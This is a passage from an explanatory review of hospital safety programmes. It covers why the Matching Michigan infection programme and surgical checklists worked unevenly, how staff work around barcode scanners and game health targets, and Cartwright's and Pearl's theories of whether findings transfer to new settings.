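The training events in England were popular, and staff especially liked hearing from people who did the same job. But some hospitals sent large, keen teams, while others sent one or two people who had not wanted to go. Staff from different units did not meet again, so most believed that whatever their own unit did was normal.

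Many staff saw the programme as a government scheme, even though its leaders included a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine and a former head of the UK's critical care nursing association. One consultant complained that it had been "dumped on top of us from above" and would have preferred the same measures to come from a professional body.

In their English study, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found little evidence of the six mechanisms. They think this helps explain why the programme added so little to the improvement already under way. However, they had observed the English units themselves but had only the leaders' recollections of Michigan. Observers in Michigan might also have found units where staff skipped the calls and ignored the infection figures. The researchers acknowledge that the Michigan programme may not have worked the way they proposed.

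### One unit transformed, five helped and eleven little changed

The researchers sorted the 17 participating units by how much staff credited the programme for the way they worked, not by how well the units performed. Some of the units where the programme had little impact followed the recommended practices closely.

In one unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. Earlier attempts to improve had achieved little, and the new data showed a high infection rate that nobody had recognised. A young consultant formed a team of doctors and nurses. At first, the team chose senior nurses to observe insertions, because they would be more confident about interrupting. Consultants had nurses observe them too, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Staff reported that infections fell to zero.

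Five units were already improving, and the programme helped them improve further. Local leaders used its national status to ask for resources and to persuade reluctant colleagues that they no longer had a choice. A senior nurse said in an interview that the programme was "merely a hook" for changes her unit already wanted to make.

In 11 of the 17 units, staff attributed little or nothing to the programme except a new system for collecting data. Each unit was supposed to have a safety team that included nurses, doctors and an executive, but in these 11 units the team barely functioned, and one met only by email. Only three of the 17 units handed out the survey meant to get staff talking about safety.

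Nine of the 17 units did not realise that the checklist was meant to be used during insertion. They used it to check the work afterwards, when it was too late to stop a mistake.

### Why the units responded differently

The government had been putting pressure on English hospitals over infections for most of a decade. Dixon-Woods and colleagues list compulsory reporting of MRSA from 2001, new powers for inspectors in 2006, and schemes in 2009 that made part of some hospitals' income depend on showing compliance. The programme's organisers promised to use infection data only for learning, but some staff suspected that officials would use the figures to judge or shame them.

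That pressure had probably also helped by introducing many staff to the practices before the programme began. The units therefore had less enthusiasm for another programme and less room to improve.

Many staff in the 11 units believed they had already solved the problem. One consultant said the only real difference from existing practice was wearing a hat. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The people in charge of introducing the programme locally were often not convinced their unit needed it either.

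Some of them may have been right, since in any given month almost two-thirds of units reported no infections. But infections are so rare in a single unit that a month without one is weak evidence of safety, and staff could easily conclude too soon that the problem had gone away.

Better figures could correct that impression, but only if staff trusted them. In the transformed unit and the five boosted ones, staff generally accepted their unit's data, and an unexpectedly high rate led them to change. Elsewhere, some doctors dismissed high rates as bad data. Others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, even where the data were too poor to show that. England had no established national system for counting these infections. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, work to create one began in 2011 in response to the programme's findings.

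Dixon-Woods and colleagues think agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence. Junior doctors inserted most of the lines, and nurses could correct them much more easily if a consultant had made clear that he or she would support the nurses. In one hospital, a nurse said the lead consultant's enthusiasm allowed nurses to tell junior doctors, "You will gown up!" A junior doctor elsewhere admitted to inserting lines with gloves but no other protective clothing, because one consultant worked that way and would make life miserable for anyone who did otherwise.

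A single enthusiast was often not enough. A nurse described how hard it was when one consultant strongly supported the programme and six others thought it was rubbish. Effective leaders let colleagues argue, followed the rules themselves and insisted that others follow them when necessary. Hospital executives could help by providing money and authority, but those who only chased missing data made the programme look like another government audit.

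The transformed unit had a high infection rate, a history of failed attempts, figures that staff believed and a determined consultant, and the study can't separate their effects. Staff in a unit that has improved may also remember their leaders as more united than they were. Tarrant and colleagues count 62 consultants or senior nurses among the 98 interviewees and only eight ordinary staff nurses, so the study may overstate how much depended on senior people.

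### Good practice without the programme

Staff in all 19 units, including the two that had not joined the programme, knew the recommended practices and widely used them. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that the programme was only one of several ways a unit can arrive at good practice. Others included government policy, professional opinion and a unit's own earlier projects.

If staff already use full drapes and chlorhexidine because of a 2007 policy, joining a programme that recommends them will change little. This helps to explain why infections fell as fast in units waiting to join as in those taking part. Comparing the two groups may therefore show no difference, even if the programme could do a lot of good in units with worse habits.

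The researchers also argue that the interventions work, and that the problem lay in how the organisers delivered them and the conditions they met. The evidence for this is thin. It rests heavily on one transformed unit, where regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement, and the researchers could not check the infection rates units reported. In the PSNet interview, Dixon-Woods says England "could have achieved so much more" with a better understanding of what made Michigan work. That may be true of units where practice was still patchy, but England as a whole finished with almost the same infection rate as Michigan.

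### What 19 units can establish

The study's small number of cases is enough to show that units in the same national programme could respond in completely different ways, and that staff could follow good practice without crediting the programme for it. Neither finding would have been visible in a national infection rate.

The study is much weaker evidence of how common each response was. The 17 participating units were about 9% of the adult units in the programme, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than at random. Even in a random sample, one transformed unit out of 17 would be compatible with a national share anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. The 19 units belonged to only nine hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, so some shared executives. None came from the last of the four groups to join, which was made up of units that had been unable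 to start earlier.

The observers saw each unit at only one point in time, so it could have changed after they left. The researchers did not audit practice systematically or examine whether a unit's size or staffing affected the result. A stronger test of their explanation would be to rate many units on infection rates, history and agreement among senior staff before a programme starts, and then see which ratings predict improvement.

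### The surgical checklist in richer and poorer hospitals

In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) used similar methods in much more varied settings. They observed operating theatres for 112 hours and interviewed 39 staff at two British university hospitals and one in a low-income African country, which they call Mbile.

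In all three hospitals, some staff thought parts of the checklist were a waste of time, and nurses found it hard to challenge a dismissive surgeon. But the British teams used the checklist in every operation the researchers saw, though often not everyone paid attention. In Mbile, teams used it erratically, and nurses often ticked boxes for checks that nobody had made. One nurse recorded a specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient. The hospital's records also always showed the operation site as marked, although it had no surgical marker pens.

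Lack of equipment was part of the reason. Mbile had too few pulse oximeters, and an anaesthetist there told the researchers that many patients would die if the hospital refused to operate without one. For that hospital, following WHO's advice to consider postponing such operations might have been more dangerous than ignoring it.

Authority mattered too. The British hospitals audited checklist use and could discipline staff who refused, and senior colleagues would support a nurse who met resistance. In Mbile, nobody monitored whether staff used the checklist, and ignoring it had no consequences. Nurses were often younger women working with male surgeons, and staff feared that challenging a superior could damage their careers. The organisers had also trained the surgeons separately from everyone else, which led to conflicting messages about how to use the checklist.

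Pressure from above may work best when staff already see the problem as worth solving and have help obtaining supplies, though these few cases can't prove it. The Michigan leaders used sanctions, but they had first persuaded staff that the infections were worth tackling and had helped hospitals obtain the supplies. The English intensive care study on its own might suggest that pressure does more harm than good, but Mbile had almost no such pressure, and its staff followed the checklist less well than those in the British hospitals.

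Mbile was only one hospital, and it had been using the checklist for one year, compared with two in Britain. The observers also affected how often teams used the checklist, which rose from few operations at the start of the two-week visit to all of them during the last two days, although teams did not fill it in any more completely. Its low use before then was probably not unusual. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, a large international study, found that reported use in the least developed countries was half that in the most developed, and that differences between patients did not explain the gap. The true gap could be wider if staff elsewhere also tick boxes for checks they have not made.

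## How staff and hospitals adapt to safety measures and targets

Staff can appear to follow an intervention while weakening its effect, for example by ticking a box for a check that nobody made. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found other examples in American hospitals where nurses scan barcodes before giving drugs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, found more in how English health services responded to government targets. Their cases illustrate four forms of adaptive resistance.

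| Form | Documented case | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the record without the act | A second nurse confirms a high-risk drug without checking it | Koppel and colleagues |
| Working around a tool | A nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the wristband | Koppel and colleagues |
| Changing what is counted | Ambulance services "correct" late arrivals so that they appear to be on time | Bevan and Hood |
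| Shifting effort from unmeasured to measured work | An eye clinic delays follow-up appointments so that it can see new patients on time | Bevan and Hood |

*Gaming* is deliberate adaptive resistance, in which people try to look good on a measure while knowingly defeating its purpose.

### Barcode scanners in American hospitals

A barcode system should catch a wrong drug or a wrong patient just before the drug is given. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer gives a warning if either doesn't match the doctor's order. Koppel and colleagues watched nurses at work, interviewed staff at five hospitals, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround, with 31 probable causes.

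Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames and supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts. If a nurse scans a copy, the computer records a correct match even if the drug goes to the wrong person. Hospitals also often required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but some of these nurses did so without looking. Surgical staff similarly tick checklist items that nobody has said aloud.

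Most of the causes were practical. Computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some drug barcodes, making them unreadable.

In the month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded giving (31,772 of 307,698). They attributed 93% of these overrides to a failed scan or a missing or unreadable barcode. Those are the nurses' own explanations, so they may understate how often nurses were rushing. The 10.3% also excludes cases where nurses scanned a copy of a patient's wristband, because these look like normal scans in the log.

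Some workarounds protect patients. If a patient urgently needs a drug and the scanner is broken, the nurse should probably give it without scanning. Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and they did not measure how many errors the workarounds caused. The scanners were useful despite the workarounds. Over one year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed the drug or the patient 23,828 times after a warning.

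Koppel and colleagues recommend fixing the equipment and the workflow, because repeating the rules may achieve little when staff cannot easily follow them. Many hospitals still have this problem. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, also lists unusable barcodes, unreliable networks and a poor fit with clinical work as barriers.

### How English intensive care units counted infections

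A hospital can also report less harm because it counts differently. During Matching Michigan, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied how intensive care units produced the infection figures they sent to the organisers. They observed 17 units for about 855 hours and interviewed 93 people there, plus 29 others by telephone. Every unit had the same written definitions, but the staff applying them used different evidence and made decisions in different ways.

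There were two definitions of a line infection. In Dixon-Woods (2013), in *What counts?*, a summary for an infection-control blog, the lead researcher explains the difference:

- A *catheter-associated* infection requires one positive sample, from the blood or the tip of the catheter, and a clinical judgement that the line is the source.
- A *catheter-related* infection requires two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Both must grow the same organism, and the laboratory must use techniques that estimate how much of it is present.

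The looser definition catches more true infections but also includes more false ones. Many English laboratories were not equipped for the stricter test, so most of the infections units reported depended on a doctor's judgement about the source. Even specialists disagreed about the definitions. Dixon-Woods and colleagues quote an infection-control nurse who remembered "a lot of sniping between consultant microbiologists" about them at a training session.

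A unit's rate also depended on how often its doctors looked for infection. Some doctors took blood samples far more often than others. They also differed in whether they routinely tested the tips of removed catheters and in how readily they started treating suspected infections.

Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, which can raise a unit's infection rate. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery, which can lower it. For example, a unit with three infections in 1,000 catheter-days has a rate of 3.0 per 1,000. If it leaves out 200 catheter-days from low-risk patients who had no infections, the rate rises to 3.75. If it instead leaves out 100 catheter-days and one infection from complex patients, the rate falls to 2.2.

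The researchers concluded that the variation was "largely artless rather than artful", and Dixon-Woods writes that gaming played little or no role. Most of the differences came from ordinary matters, such as how a unit set up its data collection or when its doctors took blood. Having to report to an outside body influenced what some units counted, but not in a consistent direction.

This conclusion is plausible, partly because a unit that wanted to look good would not leave out its safest patients. But staff who were manipulating figures would have had good reason to hide it from a visiting researcher. The study also can't show what percentage of the variation was deliberate, which would require an independent recount of the infections.

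Hospitals can't safely use such figures to rank one another, even if no one has cheated. Dixon-Woods argues against using them for league tables or financial penalties unless hospitals collect the data in the same way. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the research, also urges caution about penalties in its report *Lining Up* (2013).

### Two units with the same true infection rate

An example with invented numbers shows how much blood sampling can matter. Two units have the same number of patients with infections, but doctors in Unit B take blood samples less often and treat more patients on suspicion alone.

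| Invented figures for one year | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| True line infections | 10 | 10 |
| True rate per 1,000 catheter-days | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Infected patients whose blood doctors test | 9 | 5 |
| Uninfected patients whose blood doctors test | 200 | 50 |
| False positives (2% of uninfected patients tested) | 4 | 1 |
| Infections reported | 13 | 6 |
| Reported rate per 1,000 catheter-days | 5.2 | 2.4 |

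The example assumes that a test always finds a true infection, that false positives come from skin bacteria that get into the sample, and that doctors always blame the line for these results.

Unit A appears more than twice as dangerous as Unit B. If its doctors adopted Unit B's testing habits the following year, its reported rate would fall by 54% even though no infections had been prevented. In a before-and-after study, that fall could easily look like the effect of a safety programme.

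### Fewer blood tests in American hospitals

During a national shortage of blood-culture bottles in 2024, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals limited doctors to one set of bottles per patient per day for six months. They did this to save bottles, not to improve their infection figures. Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues (2026) studied this period of reduced testing in *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*.

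The hospitals detected 5.8 bloodstream infections of all kinds per 1,000 patient-days in the year before the limit, 4.1 during it (a fall of 30%) and 4.8 afterwards. Part of the fall probably reflects fewer contaminated samples. The fall was 23% when common skin bacteria that often cause false positives were excluded. Detected streptococcal infections fell by almost half, while detected infections with *Staphylococcus aureus* and a close relative fell by only 8%. Ladines-Lim and colleagues suggest that infections with more bacteria in the blood, or more persistent ones, are easier to find with few samples.

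The overall fall was not statistically significant in a model that accounted for the trend over time, and the number of true infections may also have changed. Still, the result shows why a falling infection count should be compared with the number of tests.

That matters more when payment depends on the count. Medicare withholds some payment from hospitals that do badly on infection measures. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure* (Schrank and Madaline, 2025) cites several statewide studies that found marked under-reporting of line infections, and a survey in which the vast majority of hospital epidemiologists thought hospitals could game the current measures. The survey doesn't show how often hospitals do so, and some of the under-reporting may be no more deliberate than it was in England.

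Schrank and Madaline debate a proposed replacement that would count any blood sample taken on or after the fourth day in hospital that grows a harmful bacterium or fungus. Nobody would have to judge whether a line was the source, which would remove one of the problems seen in England. But the count would still depend on doctors taking blood. The argument against the measure is that hospitals might avoid tests, draw too little blood or give antibiotics first, all of which could harm patients. The article recommends that hospitals also report how many blood cultures they take, as a balancing measure.

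Reported line infections fell over the two years after Medicare introduced payment penalties in 2008. Supporters argue that the penalties got hospital boards to take infections seriously. The fall is weak evidence of this on its own, since penalties give hospitals a reason both to prevent infections and to report fewer of them.

### Ambulances and waiting times in England

Deliberate manipulation is easier to see in England's health targets of the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and other health organisations, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results.

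A target set in 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. The target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Inspectors then found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. That alone probably can't explain such a large improvement. But it was also unclear when the clock started, and services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as life-threatening, so their figures were hard to compare.

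Accident and emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Official figures show that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance. Figures from such a period are a poor guide to performance in an ordinary week.

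Patient surveys suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures implied. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that is less likely to explain the rise between the two surveys.

The worst documented harm occurred in care that the targets did not cover, so accurate reporting against the targets would not have prevented it. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. The hospital's incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

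The targets also reduced long waits. By March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. An LSE research summary quotes Nicholas Timmins, a writer on health policy, as saying there is "no doubt" that the approach worked and that waits fell "sharply and steadily".

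Bevan and Hood are more cautious because nobody systematically audited the data. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Fraud on that scale is unlikely to explain most of the gap between England and the rest of the UK. It is much harder to say how many patients were worse off because hospitals neglected work the targets did not cover.

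### How to tell gaming from reasonable adaptation

Some changes to counting are plainly evasive. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, cites a study in which nurses redefined errors to avoid reporting them. Other cases are harder to judge. *Blood Culture Stewardship* (Besandre, McDougal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital system that taught doctors to consider, before ordering a test, how likely the patient was to have a bloodstream infection, and presented this as a way to reduce line-infection rates. Better-chosen tests spare patients unnecessary antibiotics, but the reported rate would also fall if doctors stopped testing patients who were infected.

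The number of blood tests falls whether doctors are skipping unnecessary tests or needed ones. To tell which is happening, independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of patients, including some whose doctors did not take blood, and look for missed infections, delayed treatment and antibiotics given without a test. If those problems did not increase, the drop in testing was probably good medicine.

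Excluding patients from a target can be reasonable too. British general practices earn some of their income by meeting quality targets, and may exclude patients for whom a treatment is unsuitable. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review, reports that practices were slightly more likely to exclude older and sicker patients, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. Both patterns could occur without gaming, because treatments are more often unsuitable for very ill people. A rise in exclusions just before the payment deadline, mainly in practices about to miss a target, would be stronger evidence of gaming.

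The ambulance spike is convincing evidence of manipulation for a similar reason. Differences in equipment or training might make a service slower, but they would not make so many ambulances arrive just before the eight-minute limit. Bevan and Hood suggest making manipulation harder by auditing the data, inspecting at random and keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards.

A hospital can test why staff use a workaround by fixing the suspected cause. If nurses stop using copied barcodes once the scanners work and the carts fit through the doors, the equipment was probably to blame. If they continue, managers should look for another reason, such as too little time, before concluding that the nurses are careless.

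## Theories of why an effect does or does not carry over

Hospitals have offered many reasons for disappointing results, including low starting rates, missing drugs and consultants who refuse to wear a gown. It is easy to find a reason that fits after a failure. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have tried the harder task of stating beforehand what must be true for an effect to carry over.

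### Cartwright's argument from "there" to "here"

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often run together: that a programme works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial supports only the claim that it works somewhere. Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, sets out what else a planner needs:

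1. The programme can play a causal role in producing the outcome there.
2. If it can play that role there, it can play it here.
3. The support factors it needs are present for at least some individuals here.

If all three premises are true, the programme will contribute to the outcome for some individuals here. Support factors are the other conditions a cause needs in order to work, as a match needs oxygen to light.

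Her reason for thinking that a trial supports only the opening premise comes from a simple equation for the outcome Y in each unit:

Y = a + bX + W

X is 1 if the unit has the programme and 0 if it doesn't. W is the contribution of causes that act separately from the programme, and a is a constant. b is the programme's effect in that unit, which depends on the unit's support factors. In an ideal trial, random assignment makes W and b the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes equals the average of b.

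The average effect in a trial depends on which units took part. Suppose a programme prevents four infections per 1,000 catheter-days in units with the right support factors and none in the others. If three-quarters of the units in a trial have those factors, the average will be three infections prevented per 1,000 catheter-days. If a quarter do, it will be one. Both results are correct, but they are not fixed properties of the programme.

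The conclusion that a programme will help some people in a new setting is modest, because the programme could still do harm overall. Weinberger (2014) makes this point in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie.

### Who fills the role

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food for their children. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition in the areas it covered. Bangladesh copied the Tamil Nadu programme. Six years later, carers in the Bangladeshi programme areas knew more about feeding, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere.

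In Cartwright's analysis, the nutrition programme had worked in Tamil Nadu by teaching the person who controlled the child's food. In Bangladesh the mother was often not that person, so teaching her could not work in the same way. Men did the shopping, and a mother who lived with her mother-in-law often had little say over meals. Families also often gave a child the programme's extra food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else.

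The nurse who watched line insertions in Michigan could stop an unsafe procedure with the backing of senior doctors and the organisers. The English nurse whose consultant ignored the gown she offered knew the same rule but could not enforce it.

Other hospital failures fit the premise about support factors. The African hospital that Aveling and colleagues studied had too few oximeters for its teams to do the oximeter check. BetterBirth's coached staff may have lacked the skills and drugs to act on any problems they found using the checklist.

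Weinberger objects that the line between a missing role and a missing support factor depends on how one describes the cause. One could say that educating mothers has the same role in both countries, but that Bangladeshi mothers lacked the support factor of control over food. The English nurse's case can also be described either way. The choice of description matters little to a hospital, which can give the nurse more backing or choose a different observer in either case.

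His other, more damaging objection is that a programme's success alone can't show which of its features mattered. "Educate the person who supervises the child" describes the Tamil Nadu programme just as well as "educate the person who controls the food", but it could lead to different advice in Bangladesh. Likewise, a Michigan nurse with a checklist had authority, but she also reminded colleagues of the steps and watched for mistakes.

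Weinberger suggests mediation analysis, in which researchers measure the steps between a cause and its outcome and estimate how much of the effect passes through each. An ordinary trial is not enough to make these estimates. Randomly assigning an intermediate step shows what that step does, but breaks its link to the programme. Measuring the steps can still show where the chain fails, as it did in BetterBirth, where practice improved but deaths did not fall.

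In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) now recommend that, before adopting a policy, planners draw the whole chain of steps that leads to its intended effect. For each step, planners list the support factors, anything that could stop the step (derailers) or weaken it (detractors), and safeguards against both. If the step is that a doctor stops when a nurse objects, a consultant's backing is a support factor and a consultant who breaks the rule is a derailer. The Michigan organisers' offer to take nurses' calls was a safeguard.

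A hospital could draw this chain in an afternoon and find a weak step before spending any money. But the chain doesn't include the numbers a planner needs to estimate how much smaller the benefit will be if half the units lack a support factor.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give conditions under which researchers can calculate an effect in a new population without running another trial there. In the simplest case, the formula is:

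P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

- **y** is the outcome, such as a line infection.
- **x** is the intervention, and **do(x)** means that someone introduces it, as in a trial. Merely observing units that already have it is different, because those units may have chosen it.
- **z** is a characteristic that can change the effect, such as a high or low starting infection rate.
- **P(y | do(x), z)** is the probability of the outcome among study units of type z that receive the intervention.
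- **P*(z)** is the share of type z in the new population, which the star denotes.
- **Σ_z** means adding up the results for every type.
- **P*(y | do(x))** is the answer, the probability of the outcome in the new population if it receives the intervention.

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the researcher can estimate its effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

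The same weights apply to infections prevented, which is the number of infections without a programme minus the number with one. In this invented example, every unit has the same number of catheter-days.

| Type of unit | Infections prevented per 1,000 catheter-days | Share of pilot units | Share of units in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| High starting rate | 3 | 80% | 20% |
| Low starting rate | 0.3 | 20% | 80% |

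The pilot prevents (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 2.46 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. The region can expect to prevent (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.84, about a third as many. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates might conclude that the region had carried out the programme badly, even though it had worked as well in each type of unit as it did in the pilot.

### When the important condition is unmeasured

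The calculation assumes that high-rate units in the region respond like those in the pilot. But their response might depend on local leadership, which nobody measured. For example, the programme might prevent 3.6 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in high-rate units where a senior doctor champions it, but only 0.6 in those where nobody does.

If 80% of the pilot's high-rate units have a champion, those high-rate units prevent (0.8 × 3.6) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 3 infections on average, as in the table. If only 20% of the region's high-rate units have one, they prevent (0.2 × 3.6) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 1.2 on average. The average across all the region's units is then (0.2 × 1.2) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.48, a little more than half of the 0.84 that the formula gave.

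The planners could have recorded every starting rate accurately and still made this mistake. If they had also measured leadership, they could have treated units with and without a champion as separate types and got the right answer. The error is likely when units volunteer for a pilot, because those with a champion are probably quicker to join.

A characteristic can also mislead researchers when it is a proxy for another. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and learn the language younger, but it may need one if New Yorkers are older. The data can look identical in both cases, so researchers must know from another source why the cities differ.

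Reported hospital infection rates have this problem because they partly reflect how often doctors take blood for testing. A region whose doctors test more will seem to have more high-rate units, so the formula will overestimate the programme's effect there. Planners also can't use this simple version of the formula if the programme itself changes z, for example if z is how often staff use full sterile drapes.

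English units started with lower infection rates than Michigan's, so they had fewer infections to prevent. That difference doesn't explain why infections fell as fast in units waiting to join the programme as in units that had joined. To explain that, a planner would also need to know how many units already followed the practices.

### Can the formula replace judgement?

Pearl and Cartwright disagree about how much can be settled mathematically. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, cites proofs that his theory is complete, meaning that if it shows a prediction needs a certain assumption, any other method must either make that assumption or replace it with a different one. He also argues that researchers often know more about how two populations differ than about why people choose a treatment, which is the problem randomised trials solve.

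In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram method, with reservations. Researchers who use it must know what the two places have in common and some of the ways they differ. A researcher who leaves a marker off some point in the diagram is claiming that the two populations work alike there, and needs evidence for that claim.

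Both sides are partly right about hospitals. A health ministry can easily count intensive care beds and infections. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on the wards to find out whether nurses dare to interrupt a consultant, and even then they could not say how much nurses' willingness to do so changed the infection rate.

Deaton and Cartwright also warn that causes can have different effects once a programme grows. A pilot can borrow a few experienced coaches, whereas a national programme may have to train hundreds of new ones. Growth can also help. The pressure to join that built up in Michigan would not have arisen in a ten-hospital pilot. Reweighting the results of a small pilot can't account for either change.

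According to *Demonstrating transportability of real-world evidence*, a 2026 paper on health technology assessment, researchers must first establish that the original study was sound, and then that three further conditions hold. Exchangeability means that similar units in the two places would respond alike. Positivity means that the study included every relevant type of unit, so a pilot with only volunteer hospitals provides no results for reluctant ones. Consistency means that the intervention is the same in both places.

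### Fidelity and adaptation

Consistency is hard to judge for a programme of checklists, training and meetings. Some researchers want hospitals to copy such a programme closely, and others want them to adapt it.

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, measure fidelity by adherence: whether staff deliver the intended content, as often and for as long as planned, to everyone who should get it. They list four influences on adherence:

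- how complex the intervention is;
- the training, manuals and feedback that support it;
- how well staff deliver it;
- how willingly people respond to it.

*A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people*, a 2026 study that used the framework, added context and recruitment to these influences.

Without a measure of fidelity, an evaluator can't tell a bad programme from a good one that staff never carried out. Carroll and colleagues also cite studies, including one of a parenting course, in which better delivery was associated with better results. Such associations may exaggerate the benefit of fidelity, as they did in BetterBirth.

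Carroll and colleagues' framework allows for adaptation. If researchers have identified a programme's essential components, an organisation can keep those and change the rest. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues recommend following the whole programme. This is cautious advice, but the written plan may leave out parts of the programme, as Michigan's did.

In *Complex interventions*, Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) argue for standardising the function of each part of an intervention and letting its form vary between settings. In Cartwright's terms, this means copying the general role instead of the particular person or tool that filled it in the original setting. A hospital could replace the nurse who watches line insertions with a senior technician, provided the technician can stop an unsafe procedure.

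How far a hospital can safely adapt an intervention depends on the component. Chopra and Shojania place standard hospital admission orders at one extreme, because ticking a box is usually enough to get the order carried out. Most of the surgical checklist is at the other extreme, because a team gains nothing from introductions that nobody listens to. The line-infection bundle falls in between. A hospital has little reason to replace chlorhexidine with a local alternative, but it may have good reason to change who watches the insertion.

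However, managers can excuse almost any change to an intervention by saying that its function remains. A hospital that drops the pause before surgery can claim that its morning meeting serves the same function. If infections don't fall, its managers can say that the function must have been missing after all. Cartwright makes a similar complaint about economists who explain all behaviour as maximising some benefit and then choose the benefit to fit the case, so that no result could count against their explanations.

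The best reply is to write down each function, and a test for it, before any site makes changes. For example:

| Component | Original form | Function | Test agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the first cut | A nurse reads the checklist aloud | Everyone stops and can raise a concern | Share of observed pauses in which surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse all stop and respond |
| Watching a line insertion | A nurse holds a checklist | Someone can stop an unsafe insertion | Share of observed lapses that someone challenges and the doctor corrects |
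| Infection report | Monthly figures from the organisers | Staff know their unit's rate and believe it | Share of staff who can give the rate and say they trust it |

The hospital with the morning meeting would fail the test for the pause if nobody stopped before the first cut. These tests would also identify a hospital that went through the steps without achieving their purpose, as Auckland's pilot hospital often did.

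Passing such a test doesn't prove that the function reduces harm. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to copy the original form and others to design their own version that meets the same tests, then compare harm in the two groups.

Local design doesn't guarantee that practice will change, either. *Conducting rigorous implementation evaluations in real word settings* (Pagano, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2026) reports on a private hospital in Sydney where surgeons, nurses and other staff agreed on their own standard steps for several kinds of surgery. Staff found the process acceptable and feasible. But when the researchers checked the records of 30 patients a year for each of four kinds of surgery, adherence had improved in only two. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether imported steps would have done better.

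### Whether the first results were too good

Some of the failures that these theories try to explain may be due to an exaggerated first result. Chance, the choice of pilot hospitals and selective publication can all exaggerate a programme's effect in a pilot. If that happens, later hospitals will get smaller effects even if they have the same staff, equipment and leadership as the pilot hospitals.

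The surgical checklist shows how large the exaggeration could be. Suppose the checklist really reduces deaths by 15%, which is compatible with the Ontario results. A study with as many patients and deaths as the eight-hospital pilot would have only about one chance in eight of finding a statistically significant fall. To be significant, the fall would have to be about a third, more than twice the true effect. Even if journals publish every study, hospitals are more likely to copy interventions that had striking results.

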